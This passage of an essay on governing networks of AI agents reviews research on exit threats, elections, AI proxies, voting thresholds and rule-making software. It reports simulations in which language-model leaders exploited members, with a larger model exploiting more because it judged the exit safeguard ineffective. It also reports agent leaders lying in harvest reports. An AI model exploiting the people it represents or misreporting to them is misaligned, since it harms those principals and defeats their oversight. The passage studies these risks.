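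Outside checks also helped in Indonesia, where Benjamin Olken studied more than 600 village road projects. *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) compares each village's reported spending with engineers' estimates of the road's actual cost. When the government raised the chance of an audit from 4 to 100 per cent, missing spending fell by eight percentage points. Encouraging villagers to monitor the projects themselves had little effect on average, and reduced missing spending only where villagers had their own reasons to take part and elites could not easily take over the process.

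Elite capture doesn't always do much damage. *Does Elite Capture Matter?* (2013), by Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, found that relatives of formal village leaders in Indonesia were more likely to receive benefits from some government welfare programmes. Yet ending this favouritism entirely would have raised the programmes' welfare gains by less than 1 per cent. The government had set the size and purpose of the programmes, which left local leaders less to take. A body that writes its own rules has no such limits, so these figures may understate what an elite could gain from controlling it.

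### When the threat of leaving works

Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026), in *The Delegation Dilemma*, worked out when members' ability to leave is enough to keep a leader honest. In their model, an agent that acts alone pays a fixed cost κ in every round, which could represent administration, monitoring or access fees. If m agents form a group, they split one κ equally, and one of them leads and decides for all. Every other member also loses ℓ per round by giving up control of its own decisions.

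Joining is worthwhile if a member's share of the cost plus this loss is no more than the cost of acting alone:

κ/m + ℓ ≤ κ, which gives m ≥ κ/(κ − ℓ).

If κ = 60 and ℓ = 45, the smallest worthwhile group has 60/(60 − 45) = 4 members. Each ordinary member then contributes 15 and loses 45, for a total of 60, the same as it would contribute alone. It does better in any larger group. If ℓ were 60 or more, joining would not be worthwhile at any group size.

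The leader can exploit a member by taking d from it in every round. A term lasts L rounds, and nobody can leave until it ends. After each round, the whole arrangement continues with probability δ, so later gains count for less. Over one term, the leader expects to gain

d(1 + δ + … + δ^(L−1)) = d(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ).

When the term ends, the exploited member notices and leaves with probability α. The remaining m − 1 members now split the fixed cost, which raises the leader's own share by

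κ/(m − 1) − κ/m = κ/(m(m − 1))

in every later round. If nobody replaces the lost member, the leader's expected loss is

αδ^L × κ/(m(m − 1)) ÷ (1 − δ).

Exploitation does not pay if this loss is at least as large as the gain. Cancelling 1 − δ and rearranging gives the largest group that exit can keep honest:

m(m − 1) ≤ ακδ^L/(d(1 − δ^L)).

If α = 0.8, δ = 0.95 and d = 1, the right-hand side is about 164 for terms of 5 rounds and 71.6 for terms of 10. The limit is 13 members with the shorter terms, since 13 × 12 = 156 and 14 × 13 = 182. It is 8 with the longer terms, because 9 × 8 = 72 is just too large. Worthwhile and honest groups therefore have 4 to 13 members with 5-round terms and 4 to 8 with 10-round terms.

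| Group size | Rise in leader's cost per round if one member leaves | Expected loss, 5-round terms (gain 4.5) | Expected loss, 10-round terms (gain 8.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.00 | 61.9 | 47.9 |
| 8 | 1.07 | 13.3 | 10.3 |
| 9 | 0.83 | 10.3 | 7.98 |
| 13 | 0.38 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| 14 | 0.33 | 4.1 | 3.2 |

When one member leaves, a leader of four loses a great deal, while a leader of 14 loses little. The same economies of scale that reduce the burden on each member of a large group also make each member less valuable to the leader. Longer terms weaken exit because the leader collects for longer and the punishment comes later, if at all. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also prove that the limit holds if a leader exploits several members at once or starts exploiting them partway through a term.

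The formula also shows how the quality of reporting affects group size. The probability α is the chance that a member notices the exploitation multiplied by the chance that it then leaves. If poor reports halved α from 0.8 to 0.4, the largest honest group with 5-round terms would shrink from 13 members to 9.

Thirty agents that wanted both low costs and honest leaders would have to split into at least three groups if leaders served 5-round terms, and at least four if they served 10-round terms. The threat of members leaving would not be enough to keep a single leader of all 30 honest. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues cite experiments with Chilean fishers that show a similar pattern. The fishers often formed a single group that included everyone when monitoring was cheap, but split into more and much smaller groups when they had no monitoring.

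The model assumes that exploited members leave with a certain probability, but does not explain why they would. In the worked example, an exploited member of a 13-member group bears a total cost of about 50.6 per round, still well below the 60 it would bear alone, so it has a good reason to leave only if an honest group will take it in. The assumption that nobody replaces a lost member is also doubtful, because a group with low costs attracts newcomers. Other checks, such as audits, legal penalties or members leaving together, could keep larger groups honest.

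Exit is nearly useless for the people on record. With 5-round terms and all other values unchanged, the shared cost would have to be more than 4,000 times larger before a representative of 833 people would care about losing one of them. Such a council needs elections and outside audits. Exit works better for small groups, such as a few operators that share one negotiator.

### Thirty agents that choose their own leaders

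Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tested the model on populations of 30 agents, all running on GPT-6 Luna, a small language model. They set κ = 1, ℓ = 0.6, d = 0.4, δ = 0.99 and 5-round terms, for which the formulas give groups of 3 to 7. Exploited members always noticed and had to leave when the term ended, so α was 1. Between terms, leaders could resign, members could leave, and free agents could volunteer to lead or join another group. The instructions told each agent to maximise its own total payoff and used the neutral term "alternative treatment" for exploitation.

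The experimenters ran five pairs of simulations, each lasting 20 terms. One simulation in each pair began with a randomly selected agent leading the other 29, and the second began without a leader.

| Result | Began with one leader | Began independently |
|---|---|---|
| Terms with at least two groups of 3 to 7 | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Share of members' rounds with exploitation, after the first term | 52.9% | 42.2% |
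| Leaders' share of the total gain from forming groups | 104.4% | 91.9% |
| Other members' share of that gain | −4.4% | 8.1% |

Several leaders coexisted in every simulation, as the theory requires, but this did not make them honest. Groups grew past the limit of seven, some to 14, then lost exploited members and formed again. When one leader started with everyone in the group, the other members ended up collectively worse off than if they had all acted alone.

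The threat of exit failed largely because leaders could find replacements. An agent that left a group could not rejoin immediately, but it had a 50% chance of regaining that option before each later choice, and other agents could join in the meantime. Some leaders wrote in their private explanations that they expected their membership to recover. For the threat to work in a real body, a constituent's departure must cause the representative a lasting loss, such as a budget that shrinks with each person who leaves and does not recover for a year.

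The choice of model also mattered. The experimenters gave GPT-6 Sol, a larger model, the same decisions that Luna had faced, with the same history but without Luna's answers. Luna volunteered to lead in 96.5 per cent of 4,551 cases and Sol in 99.2 per cent. But in 1,988 decisions about exploitation, Sol began to exploit at least one more member 41.8 per cent of the time, compared with 31.8 per cent for Luna. Sol exploited more even in groups of 3 to 7 (31.5 against 20.8 per cent), where the formula implies that exploitation should bring no gain.

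In the 440 cases where only Sol chose to exploit, Luna's explanations were mostly about the higher costs it would bear after members left, while Sol's were mostly about the newcomers who would replace them. Replacements did arrive often, so Sol may have understood the situation better. A more capable model is therefore not necessarily a safer representative, since it may be better at noticing when a safeguard doesn't work.

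These results come from agents instructed to be selfish, so they don't show how often an agent with ordinary instructions would exploit anyone. Sol never led a group of its own, so nobody knows what a society of Sol agents would look like. The explanations a model writes may not reveal what caused its decision. Five pairs of simulations are too few to settle whether the starting arrangement made a difference.

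### Elected leaders among agents

In simulations by Faulkner and colleagues, agents with an elected leader kept a shared resource going far longer than agents without one. The experimenters gave each candidate a character, ranging from altruistic (caring mainly about the group's harvest) through "prosocial" and "individualistic" to competitive (wanting to beat everyone else). Each group voted again in every cycle, so a leader could be voted out after a single cycle.

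Altruistic and prosocial candidates won most of the votes, while competitive ones often received none. Groups that elected their leader scored 16.7 per cent higher on welfare and survived 35.5 per cent longer than groups whose leader the experimenters had appointed for the whole simulation.

That average combines very different results for good and bad appointments. In groups of eight GPT-4o agents instructed to be truthful, welfare averaged 178.6 with elected leaders, 118.1 with no leader, 220.6 with a permanent prosocial leader, and 101.2 with a permanent competitive one. A group that could be sure of appointing a good leader would do better without elections. Since it usually can't be sure, elections are valuable mainly because they protect it from getting stuck with a bad one.

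The same simulations show why reporting matters. After each harvest, only the leader saw the true figures, and it wrote a report for the others. In some runs the experimenters allowed agents to lie or leave things out. When at least half the candidates were public-spirited, this did no visible harm. When three of the four were individualistic or competitive, welfare fell from 170.7 to 121.9, and the groups' average survival fell from 3.9 cycles to 1.8, out of a possible six. There were only ten runs of each kind, but the drop is large. Elections seem to work despite dishonest reports as long as voters have enough public-spirited candidates to choose from.

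Because the experimenters fixed the candidates' characters, these elections worked mainly by selecting good leaders. They provide little evidence on whether the prospect of re-election would restrain a selfish leader, and the people on record would need that restraint if every candidate had an operator's money behind him. The models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) are also well behind today's.

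### How faithfully AI proxies reproduce people

An AI proxy that speaks or votes for one person avoids the problem of a representative with 833 constituents. It can also attend every meeting, but it needs accurate information about that person's views.

Researchers disagree about what a faithful proxy should do. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) contrasts a "delegate", which votes as the person would, with a "trustee", which acts in the person's best interests, even against their immediate wishes. Most tests treat the proxy as a delegate and compare its answers with the person's own.

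Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a demanding test of this kind in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built a "digital twin" of each participant by giving a language model that person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, economic preferences and other topics. They then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 people and put the same questions to the twins. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale's range, so a twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answers 5 scores 0.83.

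| What the model knew about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The twins, at 75 per cent accuracy, were only slightly more accurate than a model that knew nothing about the person. The correlation better measures whether a twin captures how one person differs from another, and 0.20 is weak. Adding hundreds of personal answers to 14 facts such as age, education and party did not significantly improve accuracy. Peng and colleagues also found that the twins stereotyped people and behaved more rationally than people do.

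Other methods have done better. Peng and colleagues describe an earlier study in which agents built from two-hour interviews reportedly predicted people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as people reproduce their own earlier answers, though the study's data are not public. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports that models further trained on citizens' preference data predicted their policy choices better than a rule based on political orientation alone. Those models are now old, but the approach may suit a proxy better than a general personality profile because it starts from choices like those the proxy will face.

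Errors matter more when they fall on one group. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) asked two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how Americans had voted in the presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020. The models got about 85 per cent of individual votes right, but their estimate of a demographic group's vote could still be wrong by 10 points or more, because mistakes in the same direction add up instead of largely cancelling out as random ones do.

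Suppose 2,750 of the 5,000 people on record oppose the 90-day rule and 2,250 support it. If their proxies are right 85 per cent of the time, 750 proxies vote the wrong way. If 625 of those vote for the rule on behalf of opponents and only 125 vote against it on behalf of supporters, the rule passes by 2,750 votes to 2,250, although most of the people oppose it.

Asking the model several times and taking the most common answer did not remove the group errors, because the model kept making the same mistakes. Telling the model to be fair could double a group's error. When Qi and colleagues removed education from the profiles, Claude's largest error for any education group fell by 64 per cent, but removing race raised the average error for racial groups by more than 40 per cent. Whoever runs a proxy system would therefore have to test the effect of each piece of information separately. These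 models had only survey profiles to work from, so a proxy that interviews the person it represents might do better.

A proxy that disagrees with the person it represents is not always wrong. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash the policy preferences of 6,022 German voters and asked it to recommend a party to each. Just under 70 per cent of its recommendations agreed with an expert model. For a slim majority of voters, the recommended party fitted their stated preferences better than the one they had actually supported. Gemini did well as a trustee, but as a delegate it would have cast many votes differently from the voters themselves, perhaps because they cared about a candidate's honesty as well as policies. Voters who only receive advice can still decide how much such things matter, but they lose that choice if a proxy votes for them.

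### What people think of their proxies

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, compared three ways of involving 746 Americans in dividing a budget among AI safety priorities. In the first, the person joined a discussion with four AI agents. In the second, an agent interviewed the person and then joined the discussion on their behalf. In the third, a single AI interviewed the person and wrote the policy alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 when people spoke for themselves, 6.9 when an agent represented them and 6.1 when the single AI wrote the policy.

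Participants generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, and rated the process about as fair as speaking for themselves. This is limited evidence of accuracy, because people could judge only what they noticed and the study did not measure accuracy independently. Some felt they had lost control, and one wrote that his agent "was steamrolled". Participants changed their own budgets by an average of 13.9 percentage points when an agent spoke for them, slightly less than the 15.4 points when they spoke for themselves. People who send a proxy have less chance to hear arguments that might change their minds.

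Proxies can also be unequal advocates. In 5,947 simulated discussions, agents moved the group's budget closer to their principals' wishes when instructed to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state exact figures. Agents that spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence, while those on Mistral Large had less than the rest.

If stubborn agents get more, everyone has reason to ask for one, and people who don't know to ask lose out. A network could limit how much each agent may say and rotate the order of speaking, as Anthis and colleagues partly suggest, though nobody has tested whether this would equalise influence. It could also run every proxy on the same model, but then they would all share that model's mistakes.

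### Consent and correction

A person can correct a proxy only if he finds out what it has done. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) studied this on a public platform of the same name, where agents contribute opinions and rank possible group statements for absent users. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes and then joins new discussions by itself as often as the user allows. The user can edit or withdraw anything the agent has submitted, and a weekly email points out the action most likely to have misrepresented him.

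Of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the platform, only 8 had ever used these controls to revise one. Accuracy is unlikely to explain the low number, because opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike (a similarity score of 0.745) than opinions they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words. This suggests that the model added its own views where the notes didn't record the user's, although only 33 opinions came from interviews and the users interviewed may have been unusual.

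Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive. A proxy therefore needs to ask the person it represents about the specific issue before it votes, and to abstain if it gets no answer. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) also cites a finding that bias grows as developers add more model-written text to a profile, so the notes should be in the person's own words as far as possible.

Consent to one use should not count as consent to every later one. A person on record might let a proxy vote on how long operators keep copies but not on who may read his address. According to Project Liberty Institute's *AI, Agency, and Protocols* (2026), users can lose control to agents that act for them without noticing, depending on how the technical standards handle delegation, consent and revocation. A person must be able to dismiss his proxy without the help of the operator that supplied it. The institute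 adds that an agent inevitably uses information about people its user deals with, and those people have not consented.

Because so few users check, a network should not treat silence as approval when the stakes are high. For a rule like the 90-day one, the proxy could show the person its intended vote and its reason, and cast the vote only if the person confirms it. That would reduce turnout and make the proxy less convenient. For minor rules, a notice and a few days to object might be enough.

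Corrections on Habermolt mostly updated the agent's notes, which changed the opinions it would give in future but not those it had already given in similar discussions. The more discussions an agent had joined, the more old opinions its user would have to find and fix one by one. The platform also could not tell whether a user was correcting a mistake or had changed his mind, so Low and colleagues suggest asking the user. This difference matters in a binding vote because someone whose proxy misrepresented him has grounds to ask for a recount, while someone who changed his mind can wait for the next vote.

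## Proposing, adopting and revising rules

A network with well-chosen representatives can still change its rules badly. Someone has to propose each change, put it on the ballot, explain it, test it, count the votes, bring it into force and deal with complaints. Whoever controls one of these steps may get their way without a majority.

### Proposals and the agenda

If only the company that hosts the service can propose rules, the operators can reject its proposals but cannot make their own. Letting everyone propose rules could produce more proposals than anyone has time to read, because agents can write them with almost no effort. Operator A could have each of its 600 agents draft one every morning. The network could require two operators to sponsor each proposal, which would stop most frivolous ones. Requiring five agents instead would stop nobody, because operator F could supply them from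 its own 20. The people on record would need a separate way to propose rules, such as collecting 50 signatures.

Someone then decides which proposals go to a vote. Suppose the network gives every agent an equal share of the quota, and each operator has one vote on changing this. The operators could instead divide the quota equally among themselves, or in proportion to the square root of the number of agents each has.

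| Operator | Requests per hour, current rule | Square-root rule | Equal share for each operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60,000 | 37,300 | 16,667 |
| B | 20,000 | 21,500 | 16,667 |
| C | 10,000 | 15,200 | 16,667 |
| D | 5,000 | 10,800 | 16,667 |
| E | 3,000 | 8,300 | 16,667 |
| F | 2,000 | 6,800 | 16,667 |

If operators vote for whichever rule gives them the most requests, an equal share for each operator beats either of the other rules by four votes to two. But if a chair who favours A offers only the square-root rule as an alternative to the current rule, the square-root rule wins by five votes to one. A loses that vote but keeps 37,300 requests an hour, more than twice what it would have had with an equal share. At the Salt River Project, the side that lost the 2026 election kept the two offices that control what the board votes on, so it may be able to limit the board's choices in a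 similar way.

The order of votes can also change the outcome. Suppose the operators are considering stricter quotas, a fee for each request, or paying for more capacity. A and B prefer them in that order. C and D prefer fees, then capacity, then quotas, while E and F prefer capacity, then quotas, then fees. Quotas beat fees by four votes to two, fees beat capacity by four to two, and capacity beats quotas by four to two. A chair who holds a vote between two options, and then between the winner and the third, can therefore make any option win by saving it for the last vote.

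The network can limit this power by putting every properly sponsored proposal on one ballot and having voters rank them all. The order then no longer matters, but here the three options would tie, so the operators would need to agree on a tie-breaker beforehand.

### Informing voters and testing the proposal

Voters can't judge a proposal if its supporters write the only summary and leave out the drawbacks. Supporters of the 90-day rule could truthfully write that it would end the shortage without mentioning that operators might then hold 30,000 copies of personal records. The network could give opponents equal space and publish the data behind both statements. The wording of the question may also sway voters, including AI agents.

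Testing a rule before the vote can reveal mistakes that nobody noticed in the text. For a new quota, the network could use last week's request log to calculate which requests the service would have refused. But old data can't show how operators would respond to the new rule. If each operator got an equal share, A could split into six companies. Each of the 11 operators would then get about 9,091 requests, and A's companies would have 54,545 in total. A trial on part of the service's capacity might reveal such tactics, though an operator could also wait to use them until the rule applied to all of it.

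### How many should have to agree

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked how many members of a group should have to agree before it acts. They answered in the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* by balancing two costs to a member who can't predict which decisions will go against him.

The first cost is the harm a member suffers from other people's decisions. It is greatest when any single member can act for the whole group. Buchanan and Tullock imagine a town where any resident can order repairs to his own street and the property tax covers the bill. Each resident gets most of the benefit of his repairs but pays only a small part of the bill, so the town spends too much on roads. Fewer harmful decisions pass when more people have to agree, and under unanimity a member can block any decision that would harm him.

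The second cost is the time and effort of reaching agreement, which rises steeply near unanimity. If everyone must consent, each member can demand most of the gain in return for a vote. If four votes out of six are enough, a proposer can refuse an unreasonable demand and turn to somebody else. In a later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock mention towns where a fifth of the property owners in an area can block an exception to the zoning rules. Persuading four fifths of the owners is much easier than persuading them all.

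An invented example for the six operators shows how the costs combine. Let k be the number of operators who must agree, S(1 − k/6) the expected harm from bad decisions and k² the cost of reaching agreement. The total cost is

S(1 − k/6) + k².

| Operators who must agree | Agreement cost | Harm if S = 48 | Total if S = 48 | Harm if S = 72 | Total if S = 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40 | 41 | 60 | 61 |
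| 2 | 4 | 32 | 36 | 48 | 52 |
| 3 | 9 | 24 | 33 | 36 | 45 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | **32** | 24 | 40 |
| 5 | 25 | 8 | 33 | 12 | 37 |
| 6 | 36 | 0 | 36 | 0 | **36** |

Each additional consent reduces the harm by S/6, and the kth consent adds 2k − 1 to the cost of agreement. When S is 48, each consent reduces the harm by 8, so the fourth is worthwhile because it adds only 7 to the cost, but the fifth is not because it adds 9. When S is 72, each consent reduces the harm by 12, so even the sixth, which adds 11, is worthwhile.

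Choosing a threshold slightly above or below the best one adds little to the cost. With S at 48, requiring three or five operators costs 1 more than requiring four. With S at 72, requiring all six costs 1 less than requiring five, but the formula leaves out the steep rise in bargaining costs that Buchanan and Tullock expect at unanimity. If the last operator's demands added 2 to the cost, requiring five would be better.

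### Which rules need more consent

Buchanan and Tullock concluded that a group should use different thresholds for different decisions. One reason to vary the threshold is how long a decision lasts. Suppose an operator could lose up to 12 for every month a bad rule stays in force. If the rule lasts one month, the most an operator could lose, S, is 12, and the consent of one operator is enough. If it lasts four months, S is 48 and four operators should agree. At six months, S is 72 and all six should agree.

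A threshold of one doesn't mean any operator should be able to change the quota. Buchanan and Tullock point out that appointing one commissioner for road repairs costs taxpayers less than letting every resident order them. The network could likewise appoint an officer to make monthly adjustments within limits, much as Valencia's elected officers decide when the low-water procedures begin. Larger changes should require at least four operators to agree, even if the formula gives two or three, because otherwise two groups of three could adopt opposite rules.

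By this reasoning, an officer could adjust the quota to the available capacity, and a majority could decide how to divide it. Changing who may vote or how many votes a rule needs should require the agreement of five or six operators, because such changes affect every later decision. In general, collective-choice and constitutional rules should have higher thresholds than operational ones.

A rule's level doesn't reliably show how much harm it can do, though. The requirement to delete personal records immediately is an operational rule, but if a record is kept and someone steals an address from it, the theft can't be undone. Buchanan and Tullock argue that people will want something close to unanimity before the group changes established human or property rights.

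Requiring unanimity among the six operators would not protect the people on record, because all six gain from the 90-day rule. Buchanan and Tullock's calculation covers harm to group members, and the people on record aren't members unless the network admits them. The 12-member council, where the people on record hold half the seats, would protect them better than any voting threshold among the operators alone.

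### When the existing rule is the problem

High thresholds make any existing rule harder to change, including a bad one. If changing the quota required unanimity, A could keep its 60,000 requests an hour for as long as it liked. The table's harm column falls to zero at unanimity only because it excludes harm from rules that nobody can change.

Buchanan and Tullock partly answer this objection. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, they treat a failure to act together as a cost when joint action would have made people better off, and they say the cost of agreement should include the value of bargains that people never manage to make. Counting these losses fits the objection into their model but lowers the best threshold. Suppose the expected loss from blocked reforms is 4 when one operator must agree and rises by 4 with each additional operator, reaching 24 at unanimity. With S at 72, each additional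 consent now saves a net 8 instead of 12, and the best threshold falls from six to four.

If repealing a rule takes as many votes as adopting it, a higher threshold makes bad rules last longer. Each can then do more harm, which can seem to justify raising the threshold further. An expiry date limits that harm. With a threshold of five, any two operators can keep a bad rule in force indefinitely, but if the rule lapses after a year unless five vote to renew it, any two can end it. An expiry date would suit a quota, but it would be a mistake for the rule on deleting records, because two operators could remove that protection by refusing to renew it.

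Exclusion from voting is especially hard to undo because the people left out can't vote to admit themselves. If admitting the people on record takes five votes, two operators can keep them out permanently. The highest thresholds are therefore easier to justify for removing standing than for granting it, provided the network checks that newcomers are genuine and separate.

### Bringing a rule into force and undoing it

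After a vote, someone still has to change the software's settings. At Social.coop, a cooperative that runs a server on the social network Mastodon, members expect the technical team to carry out their decisions, but the team sometimes does so very slowly or not at all (Schneider, 2026, *Constitutional agents for online governance*). A network can make delays easier to spot by publishing the date a rule takes effect and letting anyone compare the settings with the rule's text.

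Operators need some notice of a rule change so they can reconfigure their agents. But notice also lets them act before a restriction begins. If the network announced that agents would lose access to home addresses next month, an operator could read them all before then.

An operator that thinks the network has applied a rule wrongly needs a way to appeal. The appeal is worth little if the official who imposed the penalty also hears it. But if every appeal suspends the penalty, an operator can keep breaking the rule by filing one appeal after another. An independent judge and a short deadline would reduce both problems.

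A rule may also fail even when everyone applies it correctly. The operators should decide in advance when they will review the rule and what result would count as failure. When they adopt a quota, for example, they could agree to vote on repealing it if the service still refuses more than 5 per cent of requests after three months. Without an agreed date, those who benefit from the quota can keep putting off the review.

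### Ostrom's principles as rules for software

Much of this procedure can be written so that software can follow it. *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions* (Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, 2012) does this for the first six of Ostrom's eight principles. It uses the Event Calculus, a logical notation for stating which events make a fact true and when it stops being true.

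The system has four roles. Members ask for resources and vote. A gatekeeper admits applicants, and a monitor reports members who take too much. The head calls votes, declares the results, allocates resources and imposes penalties. Each role gives an agent powers that are separate from its physical abilities. Any agent can send a message announcing a new rule, but the rule takes effect only if the sender has the power to declare it.

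A member agent has the power to vote on an issue if the ballot is open and the agent has not already voted on it. Suppose the system serves requests in a queue. The head opens a ballot on the allocation method, two members vote for rationing, and the head closes the ballot. The head then has a duty to declare the correct result, and the declaration makes rationing the new rule. Members can use the same process to change how the system counts their votes.

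Some of the failures described earlier remain possible. Only the head can open a ballot, so it controls the agenda, and it also hears appeals against penalties it imposed. Pitt and colleagues wrote no constitutional rules and assumed that some earlier decision had chosen the head.

They tested the principles in simulations with 100 members and 20 outsiders, half of whom took resources illegally. The shared pool held up to 10,000 units and refilled at a rate that changed every 50 steps. The table shows the total the agents took from the pool, averaged over 100 runs. The theoretical maximum was about 2,002 thousand units.

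| Members' behaviour | Principles in use | Total taken, thousands of units |
|---|---|---|
| All obeyed the rules | Boundaries and allocation rules | 780 |
| All obeyed the rules | The same, plus voting | 1,993 |
| Half were prone to overuse, and some made mistakes | Boundaries, allocation rules and voting | 765 |
| Half were prone to overuse, and some made mistakes | The same, plus monitoring | 1,000 |
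| Half were prone to overuse, and some made mistakes | The same, plus graduated penalties | 1,537 |
| Half were prone to overuse, and some made mistakes | The same, plus appeals | 1,581 |

When members obeyed the rules, voting raised the total almost to the maximum, and every pool lasted to the end. But members voted at every step, while the outside authority that replaced them in the other runs reconsidered the allocation method only every 50 steps. The authority used the same process as the members, so it would probably have done about as well if it had acted as often. The experiment suggests that adjusting the allocation method quickly when the supply changes helps, but it doesn't show that the people affected have to adjust it themselves.

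Monitoring helped when many members took too much, but it could also ruin the pool. Members who obeyed the rules together wanted about 4,500 units a step. Checking a tenth of them used another 500, and when everyone was honest this exhausted the pool before step 150 in every run. Pitt and colleagues' results show that the right set of principles depends on how members behave, so they go too far in concluding that Ostrom's principles are necessary and sufficient for lasting electronic institutions. They also programmed that behaviour themselves and left out any outside authority that might interfere.

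*Self-Governing Multi-Agent Systems* (Pitt and Mertzani, 2024) illustrates another problem with software that can change its own rules. In its example program, a statement is true if either of two tests succeeds. Running the second test deletes something the first one needs, so the answer depends on which test runs first. Pitt and Mertzani cite Peter Suber's argument that any system of rules that allows unrestricted changes to itself will end in paradox, but they leave open whether this applies to self-organising software.

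The hypothetical network could have the same problem. Suppose five operators vote to lower the threshold from five votes to four, and on the same day four vote for a new quota. The quota passes if the software counts the threshold vote first and fails if it counts the quota vote first. The network can avoid this by counting each ballot under the rules in force when that ballot opened.

### AgentCity's lawmaking procedure

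A more recent design is AgentCity (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), a proposed economy in which agents with different owners compete for tasks. Agents make the laws, software executes them, and people judge disputes. An earlier paper, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), set out a similar separation of powers. AgentCity's laws are smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that run automatically when their conditions are met. A proposal goes through six stages.

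| Stage | What happens | What could still go wrong in the hypothetical network |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Any working agent can propose a rule, normally with five sponsors | One operator can supply all five |
| Deliberation | An official agent publishes performance data, and the agents take a straw poll and debate for up to three rounds in random order | The official agent might leave out relevant data |
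| Approval | Agents rank all the proposals, each with one vote, and 60 per cent must take part | A's 600 agents are enough for a quorum and a majority |
| Compliance check | Software checks budgets, required capabilities, the separation of powers and whether the tasks fit together | A rule can pass and still be unfair |
| Codification | An official agent enters the approved terms into a template | Agents can't adopt a rule that no template fits |
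| Deployment | Software checks that the contract matches the approved proposal | An exact copy of a bad rule passes |

When voters rank every proposal, a chair can't decide the result by setting the order of votes. The winner is the proposal that beats the most others in head-to-head comparisons. A tie goes to the proposal whose worst defeat was the smallest.

AgentCity is less well protected against an operator with many agents. Its software flags agents whose rankings are suspiciously alike, and it can delay a proposal if a flagged group has enough votes to affect the result. Such an operator could try to avoid detection by having its agents agree on their first choice and vary the rest. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that small or occasional coalitions may go unnoticed. AgentCity records who owns each agent, so it could give each verified owner one vote, but Ruan and Zhang chose one vote per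 agent.

The agents' laws mostly divide projects into tasks and set budgets, deadlines and quality standards. Agents can't change the lawmaking procedure or the basic contracts, so people keep control of the collective-choice and constitutional rules, as Törnberg also recommends. A human panel with a quorum of at least five can freeze operations, order penalties and amend the constitution, which is a lot of power for one body in a system designed to separate powers. Ruan and Zhang bar anyone with a conflict of interest from the panel and require its members to rotate, but the panel can still change the constitution and then punish people under it.

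Nobody yet knows how well AgentCity works, because the main experiments were still in progress when Ruan and Zhang wrote the April 2026 version of the paper. That version reports only small pilot studies with five agents and simulated contracts. The main experiment will compare four arrangements, from no rules to the full system, with 200 agents over 200 rounds. Ruan and Zhang have stated in advance which results would count against them. For example, they will treat the lawmaking process as captured if fewer than a fifth of the agents take part.

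Ruan and Zhang plan to compare agents' compliance under contracts with their compliance under written instructions, and they call the gain from contracts an "endogenous compliance premium". "Endogenous" normally refers to rules that a group chose for itself, as in the voting experiments at Brown. But this comparison also changes how the rules are enforced, so it won't isolate the effect of choosing them. Agents may comply more simply because the software leaves them less choice. Isolating the effect would require giving some agents the same contracts without a vote.

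### Fixed code and interpretation

Fixed code is enough when a rule depends on facts that software can check. A program can count votes, apply a quota or delete a record on day 90. Because it always gives the same result for the same inputs, operators can predict what it will do. But if the 90-day rule lets an operator keep a record longer "while it investigates fraud", someone has to judge whether the investigation is genuine. Deciding whether six companies are under common control also takes judgement.

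Schneider used to argue that online communities should build their government on fixed code. A community could choose a ready-made module for referendums, for instance, and give it control over who runs the site. He now reluctantly doubts this. He writes that clear rules encourage people to look for loopholes, and that complicated systems give more power to the technical experts who understand them. Communities also adopted the idea less widely than he had hoped.

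His alternative is a bot that reads a constitution written in ordinary language and carries it out. Members could write down their values as well as exact procedures, without a programmer. His prototype, *agentic-govbot*, cites the passages it relies on, keeps a record of its actions and lets a supermajority reverse them.

Schneider was influenced by Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. As *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* explains, the 2026 version replaced a short list of principles with a long account of the reasons behind them. Anthropic hoped that a model that understood the reasons would behave better in new situations. But that document is for training a model, so it is little evidence of how consistently a bot would apply a community's bylaws. Schneider notes that a bot's answers vary and that models have biases, though he thinks a well-written constitution might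 compensate for them.

The supermajority override also gives the bot more power than it may seem to. If five of the six operators must agree to reverse its decision, any two can keep that decision in place. The network could use fixed code to count votes and apply deadlines, and let the bot propose an interpretation where the text is unclear. Any two operators, or two representatives of the people on record, could then suspend that interpretation until the council voted on it.

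## Experiments in which AI agents write their own rules

The students at Brown chose between two payoff tables that someone else had written. In several recent experiments, AI agents draft a rule themselves, vote on it and then act under it. These experiments test parts of Ostrom's argument that the student votes did not, including whether the users of a resource write good rules and correct them when conditions change.

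### A fishery with laws written in code

Much of this work builds on GovSim, a simulated fishery that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Language-model agents fish a shared lake, talk to each other and fish again. Most models available at the time emptied the lake, and even the best one avoided this less than 54 per cent of the time. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, an independent replication, reproduced most of these results and extended the test to newer models.

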